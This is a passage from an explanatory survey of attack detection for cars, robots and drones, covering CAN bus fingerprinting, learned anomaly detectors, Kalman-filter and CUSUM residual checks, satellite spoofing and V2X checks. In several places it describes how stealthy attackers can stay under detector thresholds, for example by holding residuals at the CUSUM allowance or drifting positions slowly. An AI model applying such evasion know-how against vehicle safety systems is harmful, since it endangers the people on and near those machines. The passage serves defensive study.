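Every ECU times its messages with its own clock, and no two clocks run at exactly the same speed. If a unit's clock is 50 parts per million slower than the detector's, a message due every 10 ms falls another half a microsecond behind schedule each time, which adds up to 3 ms a minute. The detector fits a straight line to the accumulated delay over time. The slope of that line, the clock skew, is the unit's fingerprint. If another unit takes over the message identifier, the slope will usually change, even though the average gap still looks like 10 ms.

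Random delays on the bus are much larger than half a microsecond, so the detector needs many messages to estimate the slope. The method works only for messages sent at regular intervals, and two units may have nearly the same skew. An attacker who has measured the real unit's skew may also be able to imitate it by adjusting the timing of the forged messages.

Voltage fingerprints are harder to imitate in software. To send a 0, a CAN transmitter raises the voltage on one wire and lowers it on the other. The exact levels and the steepness of the change depend on the chip, its power supply and its position on the wiring. The detector samples the voltages during each message. It skips the identifier, because several units may be transmitting at that point, and the acknowledgement, because the receivers send it. A classifier trained on messages from known units then estimates which unit sent the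 message. If a message has the brake unit's identifier but the infotainment unit's voltages, the detector raises an alarm.

Analysts can use voltage measurements to work out which unit to investigate. Viden, a method that Cho and Shin published in 2017, was designed to identify the attacking unit from its voltages (Liu, Gao and colleagues, *CANMentor*, 2026).

Voltage fingerprints shift with temperature and battery charge, so the detector has to keep updating them, and an attacker may be able to poison those updates. Ordinary CAN controllers pass on only bits, so the carmaker also has to pay for hardware that measures voltage. A gateway puts its own fingerprint on every message it forwards, so each bus needs its own detector. Neither clock nor voltage fingerprints help when a compromised unit sends false values under its own identifier, because the messages come from the expected hardware.

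### From payloads to an anomaly score

Learned detectors that use payloads often turn them into a single number, the anomaly score, which rises as the data become less normal.

One way to compute the score is with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Developers train it on harmless traffic, so it becomes good at reconstructing common combinations of speed, engine speed and pedal position. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar combinations less well, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. A sequence model instead predicts the next values from the last few seconds of data and compares them with the values that arrive.

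The detector that Koltai and colleagues built in 2024 is a sequence model that also uses relations between signals. The researchers selected 20 of the 77 signals on a car's bus, scaled each one by its maximum value, and sorted them into nine groups of signals that rise and fall together. Each group has its own network, which takes about three seconds of data and predicts the next value of every signal in the group. The error at time *t* is the average squared difference between prediction and measurement:

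*e(t) = (1/n) Σ (predicted − measured)²*

where *n* is the number of signals in the group.

Suppose a group contains road speed and engine speed. The network predicts 0.40 and 0.35 on the scaled axes, and the values on the bus are 0.52 and 0.34. The squared differences are 0.0144 and 0.0001, so the error, which is their mean, is 0.00725. The detector averages the last 200 errors to avoid reacting to every brief misprediction, and raises an alarm if this average exceeds its normal mean by more than three standard deviations. With a normal mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.0005, the threshold is 0.0025. If the errors are at the normal mean before the attack and stay at 0.00725 once it starts, the average crosses the threshold at the 49th abnormal error, in less than a tenth of a second at this car's message rate.

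Predicting related signals in groups, rather than using a separate network for each signal, raised the share of attacked recordings that the researchers detected from 68% to 95%. Detection with groups took an average of 0.38 seconds. Precision rose from 30% to 80%. The largest gain was for attacks that froze a signal at a constant value, which the researchers detected in 80% of recordings, up from none. The networks take up about 15 MB. On harmless recordings, they wrongly flagged 2% of messages, which on this bus means about a dozen false flags a second unless the software merges them into fewer alarms.

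More recent tests raise doubts about how well such models work on other cars. The 2026 comparison included an autoencoder and a sequence model that feeds an autoencoder, both from other research groups. On synthetic data they reached F1 scores of 86% and 88%. The scores fell to 66% and 16% on ROAD, a set of recordings from a real car on a test stand, and to 27% and 31% on recordings from another real car. These are best cases, because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds with hindsight to maximise F1. They suspect that the synthetic data contain too few signals, which behave too much alike. Adjusting the models' settings made little difference to the results.

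### Behavioural residualization

Several detectors from 2026 try to get more out of simple features. Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant (2026), in *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks*, compute 14 features from the latest messages with each identifier, including the gaps between them and the variety of their data bytes. They then express each feature relative to what is normal for that identifier:

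*r = (x − μ) / σ*

Here *x* is the measured feature, and *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation in harmless traffic with the same identifier. The result is a residual, with the identifier's normal mean as the prediction. For example, an average gap of 5 ms gives *r* = −25 for an identifier whose gaps normally average 10 ms with a standard deviation of 0.2 ms, but only −0.5 for one whose gaps average 6 ms with a standard deviation of 2 ms. A detector that uses the raw value of 5 ms cannot distinguish these cases.

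The residuals go to an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and treats a point as anomalous if only a few splits separate it from the rest. It needs no examples of attacks. The researchers tested it on Car-Hacking, a widely used dataset from a Hyundai Sonata, and on ROAD.

| Dataset and attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Hacking: forged engine speed | 99.9% | 0.4% |
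| Car-Hacking: forged gear | 99.8% | 3.2% |
| Car-Hacking: random messages | 98.1% | 14.7% |
| Car-Hacking: flooding | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| ROAD: forged wheel speeds | 100% | 2.0% |
| ROAD: forged speedometer reading | 100% | 3.8% |
| ROAD: forged coolant temperature | 100% | 2.4% |
| ROAD: random messages | 34% | 1.5% |

The residuals improve detection. On forged engine speeds, the same algorithm had an F1 of zero with raw features and 0.99 with residuals. Residuals also improved five other algorithms in most tests. The method fails on the flooding attack because the attack uses an identifier that has no normal baseline, but a simple check for unknown identifiers would detect it immediately.

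The results on ROAD need careful interpretation because the researchers calculated the normal values from the harmless part of each recording just before the attack, so the baseline fitted the car and the conditions unusually well. They also assumed that the attacker injects messages under a legitimate identifier but does not necessarily silence the real unit, so timing can contribute to detection. For forged engine speeds on Car-Hacking, the shortest gap between messages was the most informative feature. High detection rates on ROAD are therefore not evidence that the method detects masquerade attacks.

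False alarms are also a problem. For the forged coolant temperature, the reported F1 of 0.265 and detection rate of 100% imply a precision of about 15%, so roughly six out of seven alarms were false. Moving the detector between the Sonata and a Kia Soul, which share 22 identifiers, made this worse. It still detected 94–98% of attacks, but its false-positive rate was 25–47%.

The detector needs little computing time. Training took about 0.18 seconds, and scoring 20,000 sets of features took about 0.2 seconds. Peak memory was 525 MB, far too much for a small ECU, but most of it held the experiment's data table.

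### A graph detector for masquerade attacks

*Phantom of the Masquerade* (Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed, 2026) tests a detector, PhantoMasq, specifically on masquerade attacks. PhantoMasq divides the traffic into windows of 50 to 400 messages and turns each window into a graph. Each identifier is a node, with an arrow to every identifier that came directly after it. Each node also holds the mean and standard deviation of its identifier's signals. A graph neural network, which combines each node's data with its neighbours', then classifies the whole window as harmless or an attack. Training requires labelled examples of both.

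The researchers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a random attack window higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The average AUC was 0.999 for false wheel speeds and 0.988 for a speedometer forced to its maximum. For the reversing lights, where the attack changes a single bit, the average was 0.913 with the lights forced off and 0.888 with them forced on.

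A false coolant temperature was hardest to detect, with an AUC of 0.831, even though the attack sets the value to its maximum. This is because the coolant message is sent only ten times a second. A window of 50 messages lasts about 21 ms, so 78% of windows during the attack contained no coolant message and therefore nothing forged. Longer windows solve this but delay the alarm, so slow signals need a different window from fast ones.

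The AUC of 0.831 may make the detector look better than it is, since only about 5% of the windows in that test were attacks and average precision across the possible thresholds was 22%. The study gives no false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, so it's hard to say how many false alarms a driver or analyst would face. The detector had also trained on earlier parts of the same attack recordings. Most of these attacks force signals to extreme values, which Ameen and colleagues warn may make detection look easier than it would be against plausible values.

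On a laptop processor, PhantoMasq took 2.33 to 5.94 ms to process each window, mostly to build the graph. Even at its slowest, it could process 168 windows a second, while the car's traffic produced at most 45. These times don't include decoding the signals, and a car's processors are slower than a laptop's.

### A small detector with a large teacher

CANMentor, by Liu and colleagues, addresses attacks for which a detector in one car may have had hardly any examples to learn from. Each car has a neural network of less than 1 MB that classifies windows of 64 messages. When the network is less than 90% confident, the car sends the window to a large language model in the cloud to check the classification. It also sends a small random sample of the windows classified with higher confidence, because those classifications can be wrong too.

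To protect privacy, the car uploads an altered copy of the messages. Software flips a fixed share of the bits, chosen so that the type of attack remains recognisable. The researchers had trained the language model on labelled CAN traffic and on such altered copies. The car uses the model's answer if it arrives in time. Either way, the car later trains its own network on the answers, a technique called knowledge distillation.

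The researchers simulated five cars by dividing recordings from one real car so that each had a different mix of attacks. The attacks included masquerade attacks from ROAD. One simulated car, trained on little normal traffic, misclassified 73% of harmless windows as attacks before distillation and about 6% after. Another had only two training examples of the coolant attack. It detected less than 1% of those attack windows before distillation and 73–90% after, depending on the language model. Misclassifying 6% of harmless windows still causes far too many false alarms for continuous use, but the share was below 1% in the other cars that the researchers retrained on ROAD.

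The small network needed 0.6 ms per window on a laptop with a graphics processor. Preparing an altered copy took another 3.6 ms on ROAD, and the language model took 27 to 31 ms, not counting the mobile connection. The approach depends on how well the teacher models the particular car's traffic. When the researchers trained one language model on Car-Hacking and tested it on ROAD, it distinguished normal traffic from random messages with only 64% accuracy. Conventional networks of up to 3 GB did no better than chance.

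Khandelwal and Shreejith (2026), in *Deep Defence on Wheels*, tested hardware closer to what a car might contain. They put two detectors on one programmable chip: a supervised network that classifies every message, and an autoencoder that examines the order of 100 identifiers at a time. The supervised network takes 0.25 ms and 0.8 millijoules per message, so at 2,000 messages a second it is busy half the time and uses about 1.6 watts. The autoencoder takes 0.42 ms, but at that rate 100 messages take 50 ms to arrive, so most of the delay comes from collecting the data. The researchers report accuracies above 99.9% for the supervised network and above 99% for the autoencoder, but they used public datasets of the kind that Koltai and colleagues found to be poor predictors of performance elsewhere.

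### The ROS 2 message graph

The nodes, topics and connections on a ROS 2 robot also form a graph, which should change little once the robot is finished. If only the planner normally publishes velocities, a second publisher on that topic is suspicious, and so is a planner that suddenly disappears. Detectors can check the graph against a fixed list, then examine message rates and contents much as they would on a CAN bus. The list has to allow for legitimate nodes that may start and stop while the robot works.

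Standard ROS 2 monitoring tools, including the recorder rosbag2, join the system as additional nodes, which adds load and changes the graph that the detector monitors. *ros2probe* (2026) presents a tool that instead observes the traffic from outside the ROS 2 network.

The security extensions, known as SROS 2, let nodes prove their identity with certificates, restrict which topics each node may use, and encrypt messages. The robot-arm attack by Shen and colleagues showed that these protections do not guarantee that a message's contents are true. Encryption also makes some detection harder, because an observer without the keys can measure the timing and size of messages but cannot read them.

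Even with security switched on, ROS 2 nodes announce themselves so that others can find them. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), these announcements reveal participants and topics in enough detail for an attacker to map the robot's software. The survey also reports that security adds more overhead per message when ROS 2 guarantees delivery, which matters for control messages sent 100 to 1,000 times a second.

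### Learning to detect attacks on robots

Training on labelled examples makes detection much more accurate. *Securing Swarms* (Boone and Afghah, 2025) cites a comparison by Da Silva, Santoso and Zheng, who simulated attackers flooding a ROS 2 topic with messages. A supervised neural network detected the attacks with 97% accuracy, while an unsupervised autoencoder reached 64%.

The supervised network was trained on labelled examples of flooding, while the autoencoder had no labels. A flood can consist of ordinary messages, which an autoencoder may reconstruct well, and a busy robot can produce harmless bursts that it reconstructs badly. This probably explains much of the gap. The supervised network could lose its advantage when faced with a new kind of attack.

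Labelled data on attacks against robots is scarce. ROSPaCe (Puccetti et al., 2024) was the first dataset to combine synchronised data from the network, the operating system and ROS 2. It contains about 30 million records from four days of operation, with six attacks that either explore the system or disrupt it. One crashes a ROS 2 node, which a detector using only network data might miss. The recorded system monitors the condition of train carriages, so the dataset is of limited use for learning how a moving robot behaves. Of its roughly 480 columns, 452 describe network traffic and only five come from the ROS 2 monitor. Attacks make up 78% of the records, far more than a working robot would encounter.

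Boone and Afghah tried to compensate for the shortage of labels by transferring knowledge from another kind of system. Their labelled data came from the network of an industrial water tank and their unlabelled data from ROSPaCe, so the study does not test transfer from one ROS 2 robot to another. Two neural networks, one for each dataset, convert sequences of 25 records into a common representation. A third network is trained to identify which dataset a sequence came from, while the first two are trained to make it fail. This is meant to place attacks on the tank and attacks on the ROS 2 system close together in the common representation. A clustering algorithm then divides the sequences into two groups, attack and harmless.

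The method reached 99% accuracy on the water tank and 88% on ROSPaCe, where it detected 95% of attacks with 89% precision. The ROSPaCe figures imply that about 73% of the test sequences were attacks and that the detector flagged roughly a third of the harmless ones. On a robot that is rarely attacked, nearly all of the detector's alarms would be false. One of the simpler detectors in the study scored even higher, with 94.7% accuracy, 94.7% precision and a 100% detection rate, but these figures are possible only if it flagged practically every record as an attack.

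## Detecting false sensor readings with models of motion

Checks of timing, message order and voltage can't detect false readings from a sensor that an attacker has deceived from outside. But the readings may conflict with physics. A car slows down when its brakes are on, and a drone tilts forward when its rear rotors spin faster than its front ones. A detector with a model of these relations can predict a sensor's next reading from the machine's recent motion and commands, then measure how far the actual reading is from the prediction.

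### Predicting the next reading

Suppose a warehouse robot is moving along a straight aisle at 2 m/s, its controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², and the detector makes a prediction every 0.1 seconds. In one step the robot should advance about 0.2 m and its speed should rise to 2.1 m/s. If the position sensor reports an advance of 0.9 m, the residual is 0.7 m. Engineers usually write such a model with matrices, so that the same form works for machines with many sensors:

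*x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)*

*y(k) = C x(k)*

At step *k*, *x* is the machine's state (its position and speed), *u* is the command and *y* is the predicted reading. *A* describes how the state changes on its own, *B* how commands change it, and *C* which parts of the state the sensor measures.

A linear model like this one is often too crude for a turning car. A common alternative is the bicycle model, which merges each axle's two wheels into one. Its inputs are the steering angle and the acceleration. The heading and the steering angle determine the direction of travel, and the car moves in that direction at its current speed. The heading changes faster at higher speeds and with sharper steering.

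For example, a car might have 2.7 m between its axles and its centre of gravity halfway between them. At 10 m/s, with the front wheels turned by 5 degrees, the model predicts that the heading will change by about 19 degrees a second. If the gyroscope measures only 10 degrees a second, either a reading is false or the model no longer fits, perhaps because the tyres are slipping on ice.

A drone with four rotors needs twelve equations, which track its position, speed, tilt and rotation. The lift depends on the sum of the squared rotor speeds, and the tilt on the differences between them. The equations are the same for every such drone, but the mass, the length of the arms and the thrust of the rotors vary. Engineers can estimate these numbers from trusted runs, which are recordings made when they are confident that nobody is interfering. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*,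 recorded several flights in which a drone took off, climbed to a set height and flew to a target. Software then searched for the parameters *P* that minimise the total squared error:

*Σ (predicted reading with P − recorded reading)²*

The researchers did this once per drone. They preferred known equations to a neural network because a network may learn behaviour that no real drone shows, and its alarms are hard to interpret. A residual in the equation for roll, by contrast, points to a problem with the roll measurement or the motors that control it.

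### The Kalman filter

Predictions drift if the model runs for long without correction, because small errors add up. Sensor readings don't drift in the same way, but they are noisy. A Kalman filter combines the two. At each step it predicts the state, compares the prediction with the reading, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading:

*new estimate = prediction + K × residual*

The gain *K* depends on how uncertain the prediction and the reading are. For a single quantity that the sensor measures directly, it is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of both variances. Suppose the filter predicts a position of 100 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the satellite receiver reports 103 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. The variances are 1 and 4, so *K* is 0.2. The residual is 3 m, so the new estimate is 100 + 0.2 × 3 = 100.6 m, and the filter starts its next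 prediction from that value.

The ordinary Kalman filter requires a linear model. The bicycle model and models of drones are nonlinear, so engineers use the extended Kalman filter, which makes a new linear approximation of the model at every step. This works well in gentle motion but less well in sharp turns and sudden stops.

The correction step also creates a weakness, because it pulls the estimate towards false readings. A false position that suddenly jumps by 50 m produces a large residual, which is easy to detect. But if the false position moves away by a few centimetres at a time, the estimate follows it and each new residual stays small. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual-based detectors on drones respond well to an abrupt offset but can fail to raise an alarm for a long time during a slow drift.

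### Accumulating residuals with CUSUM

The 3 m residual in the example is no reason for an alarm, because residuals of that size are ordinary when the expected variance is 5, the sum of the two variances. A standard test squares the residual, divides it by the expected variance (here 9/5 = 1.8) and compares the result with a threshold from the chi-squared distribution. That threshold assumes normally distributed noise, but real sensors produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution predicts. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) therefore uses a detector with a threshold taken from a percentile of attack-free data.

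Testing each residual separately also misses weak but persistent errors. The CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum") adds them up:

*S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b)*

*S* starts at zero, *r* is the residual, and *b* is an allowance that the rule subtracts at every step. In normal operation most residuals are smaller than *b*, so *S* keeps returning to zero. During an attack *S* climbs, and the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

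With *b* = 0.5, a threshold of 5 and no noise, a constant residual of 1.5 raises *S* by 1 at each step. *S* reaches the threshold at the fifth step and exceeds it at the sixth.

| Constant residual | Growth of *S* per step | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.5 | 1st step |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3rd step |
| 1.5 | 1 | 6th step |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 51st step |
| 0.5 | 0 | Never |

An attacker who knows the settings can therefore hold a residual of 0.5 indefinitely. The rule still limits the total, because *S* grows by at least |*r*| − *b* at each step. The residuals in any *n* steps can add up to at most 5 + 0.5*n* without an alarm, or 55 in 100 steps.

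How much harm this allows depends on the machine. In a filter that tracks only position, with a gain of 0.2, a lasting residual of 0.5 m pushes the estimate 0.1 m further from the truth at every step. At ten steps a second, the estimate drifts by one metre per second unless another sensor corrects it. The controller then steers the machine off its route because the false estimate makes it appear to be off course.

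Lowering *b* would tighten the limit, but *b* has to stay above the typical residual of a machine that is not under attack, or false alarms would be constant. The model's accuracy therefore determines how much an attacker can falsify readings without being detected.

### Control invariants and SAVIOR

In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) modelled a vehicle's physics and control software together, so that they could predict its commands as well as its motion. They called the resulting relations control invariants, because they should hold whatever the vehicle is doing. They built checks of these invariants into the control programs of eleven vehicles, including drones and ground rovers. The checks detected false sensor readings, false motor signals and altered control parameters, with little extra computation.

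Earlier work used linear models and added up errors over a fixed time window before starting again from zero. SAVIOR, a detector by Quinonez and colleagues, uses the nonlinear equations of motion with an extended Kalman filter, and replaces the fixed window with a cumulative sum (CUSUM). A weak attack that straddles two windows may stay below the threshold in each, but CUSUM does not reset at fixed times.

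Quinonez and colleagues tested SAVIOR on an Intel Aero drone, in a flight simulator and on a model car that used a camera to follow a line. When they gave the drone's autopilot false satellite positions, the detector raised an alarm after 0.2 seconds. When they shifted the apparent position of the car's line by half a metre, the alarm came after 0.1 seconds. They made these attacks by replacing readings in software, so the tests don't include the difficulty of aiming a transmitter or a projector at a moving machine.

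In tests on the drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false-positive rate below 2%. The linear model with a time window detected as many only with a false-positive rate of about 40%. The researchers also tested the worst case, in which an attacker knows the model and keeps the score just within the threshold. With the older method, a 20-second attack of this kind on the altitude reading crashed the drone. With SAVIOR, the drone's altitude changed slowly and recovered when the attack ended.

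Detection rates cannot be used to compare detectors in this worst case, because the attack is by definition undetected. Quinonez and colleagues instead measured the largest deviation that an undetected attacker could cause within 35 seconds and plotted it against the average time between false alarms. SAVIOR allowed much smaller deviations than the older method.

In simulation, a gust of wind made the drone oscillate in ways that the model's equations did not cover, and the detector raised false alarms. Adding a wind sensor and a wind term to the model eliminated the false alarms, but it meant buying and protecting another sensor. The detector used only about 5% of processor time on the drone and less than 3% on the car.

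### What small, sustained deviations can do

Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, examined how far an undetected attacker could divert a vehicle protected by control invariants, a Kalman filter detector or both. They assumed that the attacker could already run code on the vehicle and alter its sensor readings, and had observed enough missions to estimate the model and thresholds. Recordings of five to seven missions were usually enough for an accurate model.

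On flights of 50 m, a real drone ended up 11 m off course on average with the control invariants detector, and 8 m with either the Kalman filter detector or both together. A real rover strayed 9 m from a 36 m route with both detectors running. For longer missions the researchers used a simulator, in which a drone deviated by 30 m on a 100 m mission and by more than 100 m on a 5 km mission. These figures don't fit the researchers' description of the growth as almost linear, since 30 m per 100 m would give 1,500 m over 5 km. Missing a destination by 100 m without an alarm would be a serious problem for a delivery service, but this has not been shown on a real 5 km flight.

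Much of the deviation came from loose thresholds. The control invariants on the real drone allowed an accumulated yaw error (error in the direction the drone faces) of 60 degrees within two seconds. When the researchers simulated a detector with the tighter settings published for another drone, 5.6 degrees of roll within 1.8 seconds, the deviation over 50 m fell to 4 m.

The model fitted well in steady flight but badly when the flight mode changed. During take-off and landing, its error in the roll angle reached 11 degrees. A single detection threshold has to be high enough to allow for that error throughout the flight. In simulation, an attack timed to the start of the landing crashed the drone.

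Dash and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for each flight mode and time windows of varying length, but tested neither. Separate models for each mode would reduce the error during landing, whereas separate thresholds would only confine the loose threshold to that mode. In both designs, the detector must get the current mode from a source the attacker can't change. Otherwise the attacker could make the detector apply the landing settings in mid-flight.

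*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) traces the underlying problem to earlier research on power grids, where carefully structured false measurements passed the standard residual tests. Keeping the model secret offers little protection. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications* (2026) describes research that constructs such attacks from observed behaviour alone. This matters because risk assessments under ISO/SAE 21434 rate an attack as less feasible if it requires inside knowledge.

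### Tighter models

A more accurate model should make it harder for an attacker to falsify readings undetected. In *AVMON*, Abdo, Malek and colleagues (2024) reduced the model's error in two steps. They first used an optimisation algorithm to tune the filter's assumptions about noise to the particular vehicle. They then trained a neural network to predict the filter's remaining error, and subtracted that prediction from the residual. The network can learn regular effects that the equations omit, such as how the vehicle behaves in a familiar kind of turn.

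The table shows how far the predicted positions were from the true ones.

| Model | Average error, closed circuit | Largest error, closed circuit | Average error, straight track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | 1.77 m | 8.92 m | 0.08 m |
| With tuned noise settings | 1.06 m | 6.46 m | 0.04 m |
| With tuning and neural network | 0.16 m | 0.49 m | 0.03 m |

There was little room for improvement on the straight track, but on the circuit the average error fell by about 90%. AVMON, the complete detector, also replaces CUSUM with a method that gives recent data more weight. In tests with a ground vehicle, it detected false position offsets of less than 1 m, while SAVIOR detected only those above 5 m. AVMON also raised the alarm 0.6 seconds earlier on average.

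SAVIOR would have needed a false-positive rate above 30% to match AVMON's sensitivity on a drone, compared with less than 1% for AVMON. SAVIOR's developers had reported a rate below 2%. The difference may come from the routes, since Abdo and colleagues included sharp turns and mid-air stops. In both papers, the developers of the newer method ran the comparison and found a false-positive rate of 30–40% for the older one.

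A learned correction works best in conditions similar to its training data. AVMON produced fewer false alarms than SAVIOR in wind and rain, but Abdo and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy may drop in completely new conditions. If AVMON has to keep learning to cope with new conditions, an attacker may be able to influence what it learns. A later section covers this risk.

Even a tighter model only slows down a stealthy attacker. Abdo and colleagues argue that the delay is still useful because it may give a slower, independent check, such as a position estimate from roadside equipment, time to reveal the accumulated error.

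### Satellite spoofing and independent sensors

An independent check matters most for position. Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and their structure is public, so a nearby transmitter can imitate and overpower them. In a "carry-off" attack, the false signals start aligned with the real ones and gradually take over, so the reported position does not jump. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) mentions that spoofing disrupted US Customs and Border Protection drone missions near the Mexican border.

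A receiver can check properties of the signals, such as their strength or the frequency shift caused by the satellites' motion. The survey describes such checks as simple and inexpensive, but effective only against crude attacks. A more refined check uses the direction of the signals. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so turning the antenna should affect each one's signal differently, whereas signals from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) presents a method that detects the resulting unnatural symmetry using signal-strength data that ordinary receivers already provide, without a special antenna.

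Wheel sensors, cameras, lidar and inertial units can also help estimate how a machine has moved. A radio transmitter that imitates satellites does not affect them directly, but it may do so indirectly. The same 2025 paper describes how spoofing in aviation also corrupted an aircraft's inertial reference system, which should have served as a backup, because the system takes periodic updates from the satellite receiver. A designer therefore has to check where a second sensor's data come from before relying on it.

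Two sensors of the same type can share a weakness. Sound at a gyroscope's resonant frequency can make it report rotation that isn't happening. Some drone flight controllers therefore contain several inertial units that resonate at different frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one may leave the others unaffected.

Most vehicles already combine their sensors' readings (sensor fusion), often with a Kalman filter. Zhang and colleagues found in their 2025 survey that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion. Success against one sensor is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a complete vehicle. If an attacker removes an obstacle from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it.

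The survey also identifies two practical difficulties for attackers. Satellite spoofing in the field is usually accurate only to within metres, because of noise and because the attacker knows little about the target's hardware. The attacker also has to sustain the error, since a fusion filter corrects brief disturbances. Both difficulties help a detector that checks whether readings are consistent over time. Fusion is still not safe, however, because the weight it gives each sensor changes from moment to moment, and attackers can exploit periods when the satellite position dominates.

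### Comparing lane detection with satellite position

An attack of this type, called FusionRipper, led to one of the most thorough tests of a cross-sensor check. The attack uses satellite spoofing to push a self-driving car's fused position estimate sideways when the other sensors are uncertain, so the car steers the opposite way, off the road or into oncoming traffic. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) first tried SAVIOR, which did little better than random guessing at detecting the attack.

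They suggest two reasons. Real driving is harder to model because it is more varied than a small robot's movements, and even a sideways error of 1 to 2 m is dangerous on a road. A 5 m error may be tolerable for a drone in open air, but it puts a car in another lane.

The LD3 detector uses the camera instead of a model of the car's motion. Lane detection software finds the lane markings in the image and measures how far the car is from the centre of its lane. LD3 also calculates this distance using the fused position and a detailed map. The difference between the two distances is the residual, which CUSUM accumulates. If the fused position puts the car 0.8 m left of the centre and the camera puts it 0.1 m to the right, the residual is 0.9 m.

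This is a better residual than the one from a motion model, because it compares two direct measurements of what the attacker is trying to change. Without an attack, the two distances never differed by more than 0.6 m. The researchers compared LD3 with SAVIOR on 562 attack traces, based on sensor recordings from local roads and highways. LD3 detected every attack without a false alarm, and on average the car had moved less than half a metre by then. The researchers tried a range of settings, and at least one of them separated all the attacks from normal driving. A carmaker would have to choose the setting before knowing the attacks.

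The team also ran LD3 on a self-driving test vehicle, 2.7 m long, in a car park with a marked lane. They added the false deviations to the position estimate in software and drove at 2 and 4 m/s. The detector responded when the vehicle was about half a metre off centre, and the vehicle stopped within its lane. Without the detector, the team had to press the emergency button to keep it from hitting the kerb. (How a vehicle can stop safely when it doesn't know which sensor to trust is a question for the section on responding to an alarm.)

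Lane detection needs visible markings, although Shen, Luo and colleagues calculated that only 15 of 1,813 starting points for successful attacks led to a stretch of road without them. It also measures only sideways position, so it would not reveal a false position further along the same lane. An attacker could defeat the comparison by deceiving the camera and the position estimate at the same time and in the same way. The researchers consider this very hard, because known attacks on lane detection require patterns placed on the road in advance, and nobody can predict exactly where the satellite attack will take effect.

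Such a comparison requires at least one reading that the attacker does not control. On the tampered robot arm, for example, the attacker's program could make all the joint readings agree. Comparing positions across several machines, covered in the next section, can add independent evidence.

### Adding movements to expose false sensors

All the detectors described so far are passive, in that they wait for a discrepancy large enough to notice. A stealthy attacker can avoid creating one by simulating how the machine should behave and supplying readings that fit. Active detection makes this harder by adding small movements that the attacker does not know about and checking whether they show up in the readings. If the controller briefly accelerates a drone to the left, genuine position readings will show the movement, but forged readings based on the planned route will not.

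Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, developed a method that works even if several sensors are false at once. It divides the sensors into trusted and suspicious ones. From the trusted readings, the known commands and the maximum noise, the detector calculates the set of all states the drone could be in, and from that the set of readings that each suspicious sensor could honestly produce. A reading outside its set must be false, provided that the assumptions about noise hold. (A zonotope is a many-sided shape that makes such sets quick to compute.)

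At each step, software chooses the added movement that should make the possible genuine readings differ most from the possible forged ones. It does this for every combination of sensors that might be under attack, and drops combinations as the evidence rules them out.

The researchers simulated a drone on a spiral path of 80 m radius. An attacker falsified its satellite and lidar positions while staying below the thresholds of a standard Kalman filter detector, and the drone visibly left its path without triggering an alarm. The added movements then revealed that both sensors' readings were false.

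| Attack | Satellite receiver exposed | Lidar exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Step 17 (1.7 seconds) | Step 46 (4.6 seconds) |
| Stronger | Step 7 (0.7 seconds) | Step 14 (1.4 seconds) |

A stronger attack moves the false readings further from the true state, so it is detected sooner. An attacker who wants to stay undetected for longer must therefore use a weaker attack, which causes less harm.

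The results look promising, but several features of the simulation favour the method. The trusted inertial unit measures speed directly and fairly accurately in the simulation. Real inertial units measure acceleration and rotation, and speeds calculated from them drift. The added accelerations could reach 2 m/s² along each axis, about a fifth of gravity, which a camera drone or a vehicle with passengers might not tolerate. Tian and colleagues calculated that a limit of 2.94 m/s² would guarantee separation in their advance predictions, so their 2 m/s² limit worked without that guarantee. They did not run the same check without the added movements, so it's unclear how much of the success was due to the movements and how much to the trusted sensors.

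The operator also needs a reason to start the method. In the simulation, the detector's outputs had already made the satellite receiver and lidar look suspicious when the exposure began, without triggering an alarm. If the operator places a compromised sensor in the trusted group, the calculated sets will be wrong.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) addresses part of this difficulty. Its method treats alarms as evidence rather than proof, using them to update the probability that each sensor is under attack, and uses active learning to gather more information. It clearly outperformed earlier methods based on Kalman filters, particularly when attacks lasted long or affected several sensors. The test was a simulated cart balancing a pole, a standard exercise in control engineering, and the method has yet to be tried on real drones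 and ground vehicles.

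## Checking what other vehicles and robots report

The detectors in the previous section compare a machine's sensor readings with each other or with a model of its motion. A V2X message contains readings from another machine, so the receiver has to judge them without access to that machine.

European vehicles send three main kinds of message. A cooperative awareness message gives the sender's position, speed and heading. A moving car may broadcast ten of these a second. A collective perception message lists objects that the sender's sensors have detected. A third kind warns of events such as an accident or emergency braking. North American vehicles send a basic safety message, which is similar to the cooperative awareness message.

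Senders sign their messages with a key tied to a certificate, but anyone who controls a vehicle with a valid certificate can sign a message that reports a false position, speed or event. In an example from *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026), a car approaching a junction sends false reports that make another car underestimate the risk of a side collision. Misbehaviour detection is the search for false contents in correctly signed messages.

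### Checks on one sender's messages

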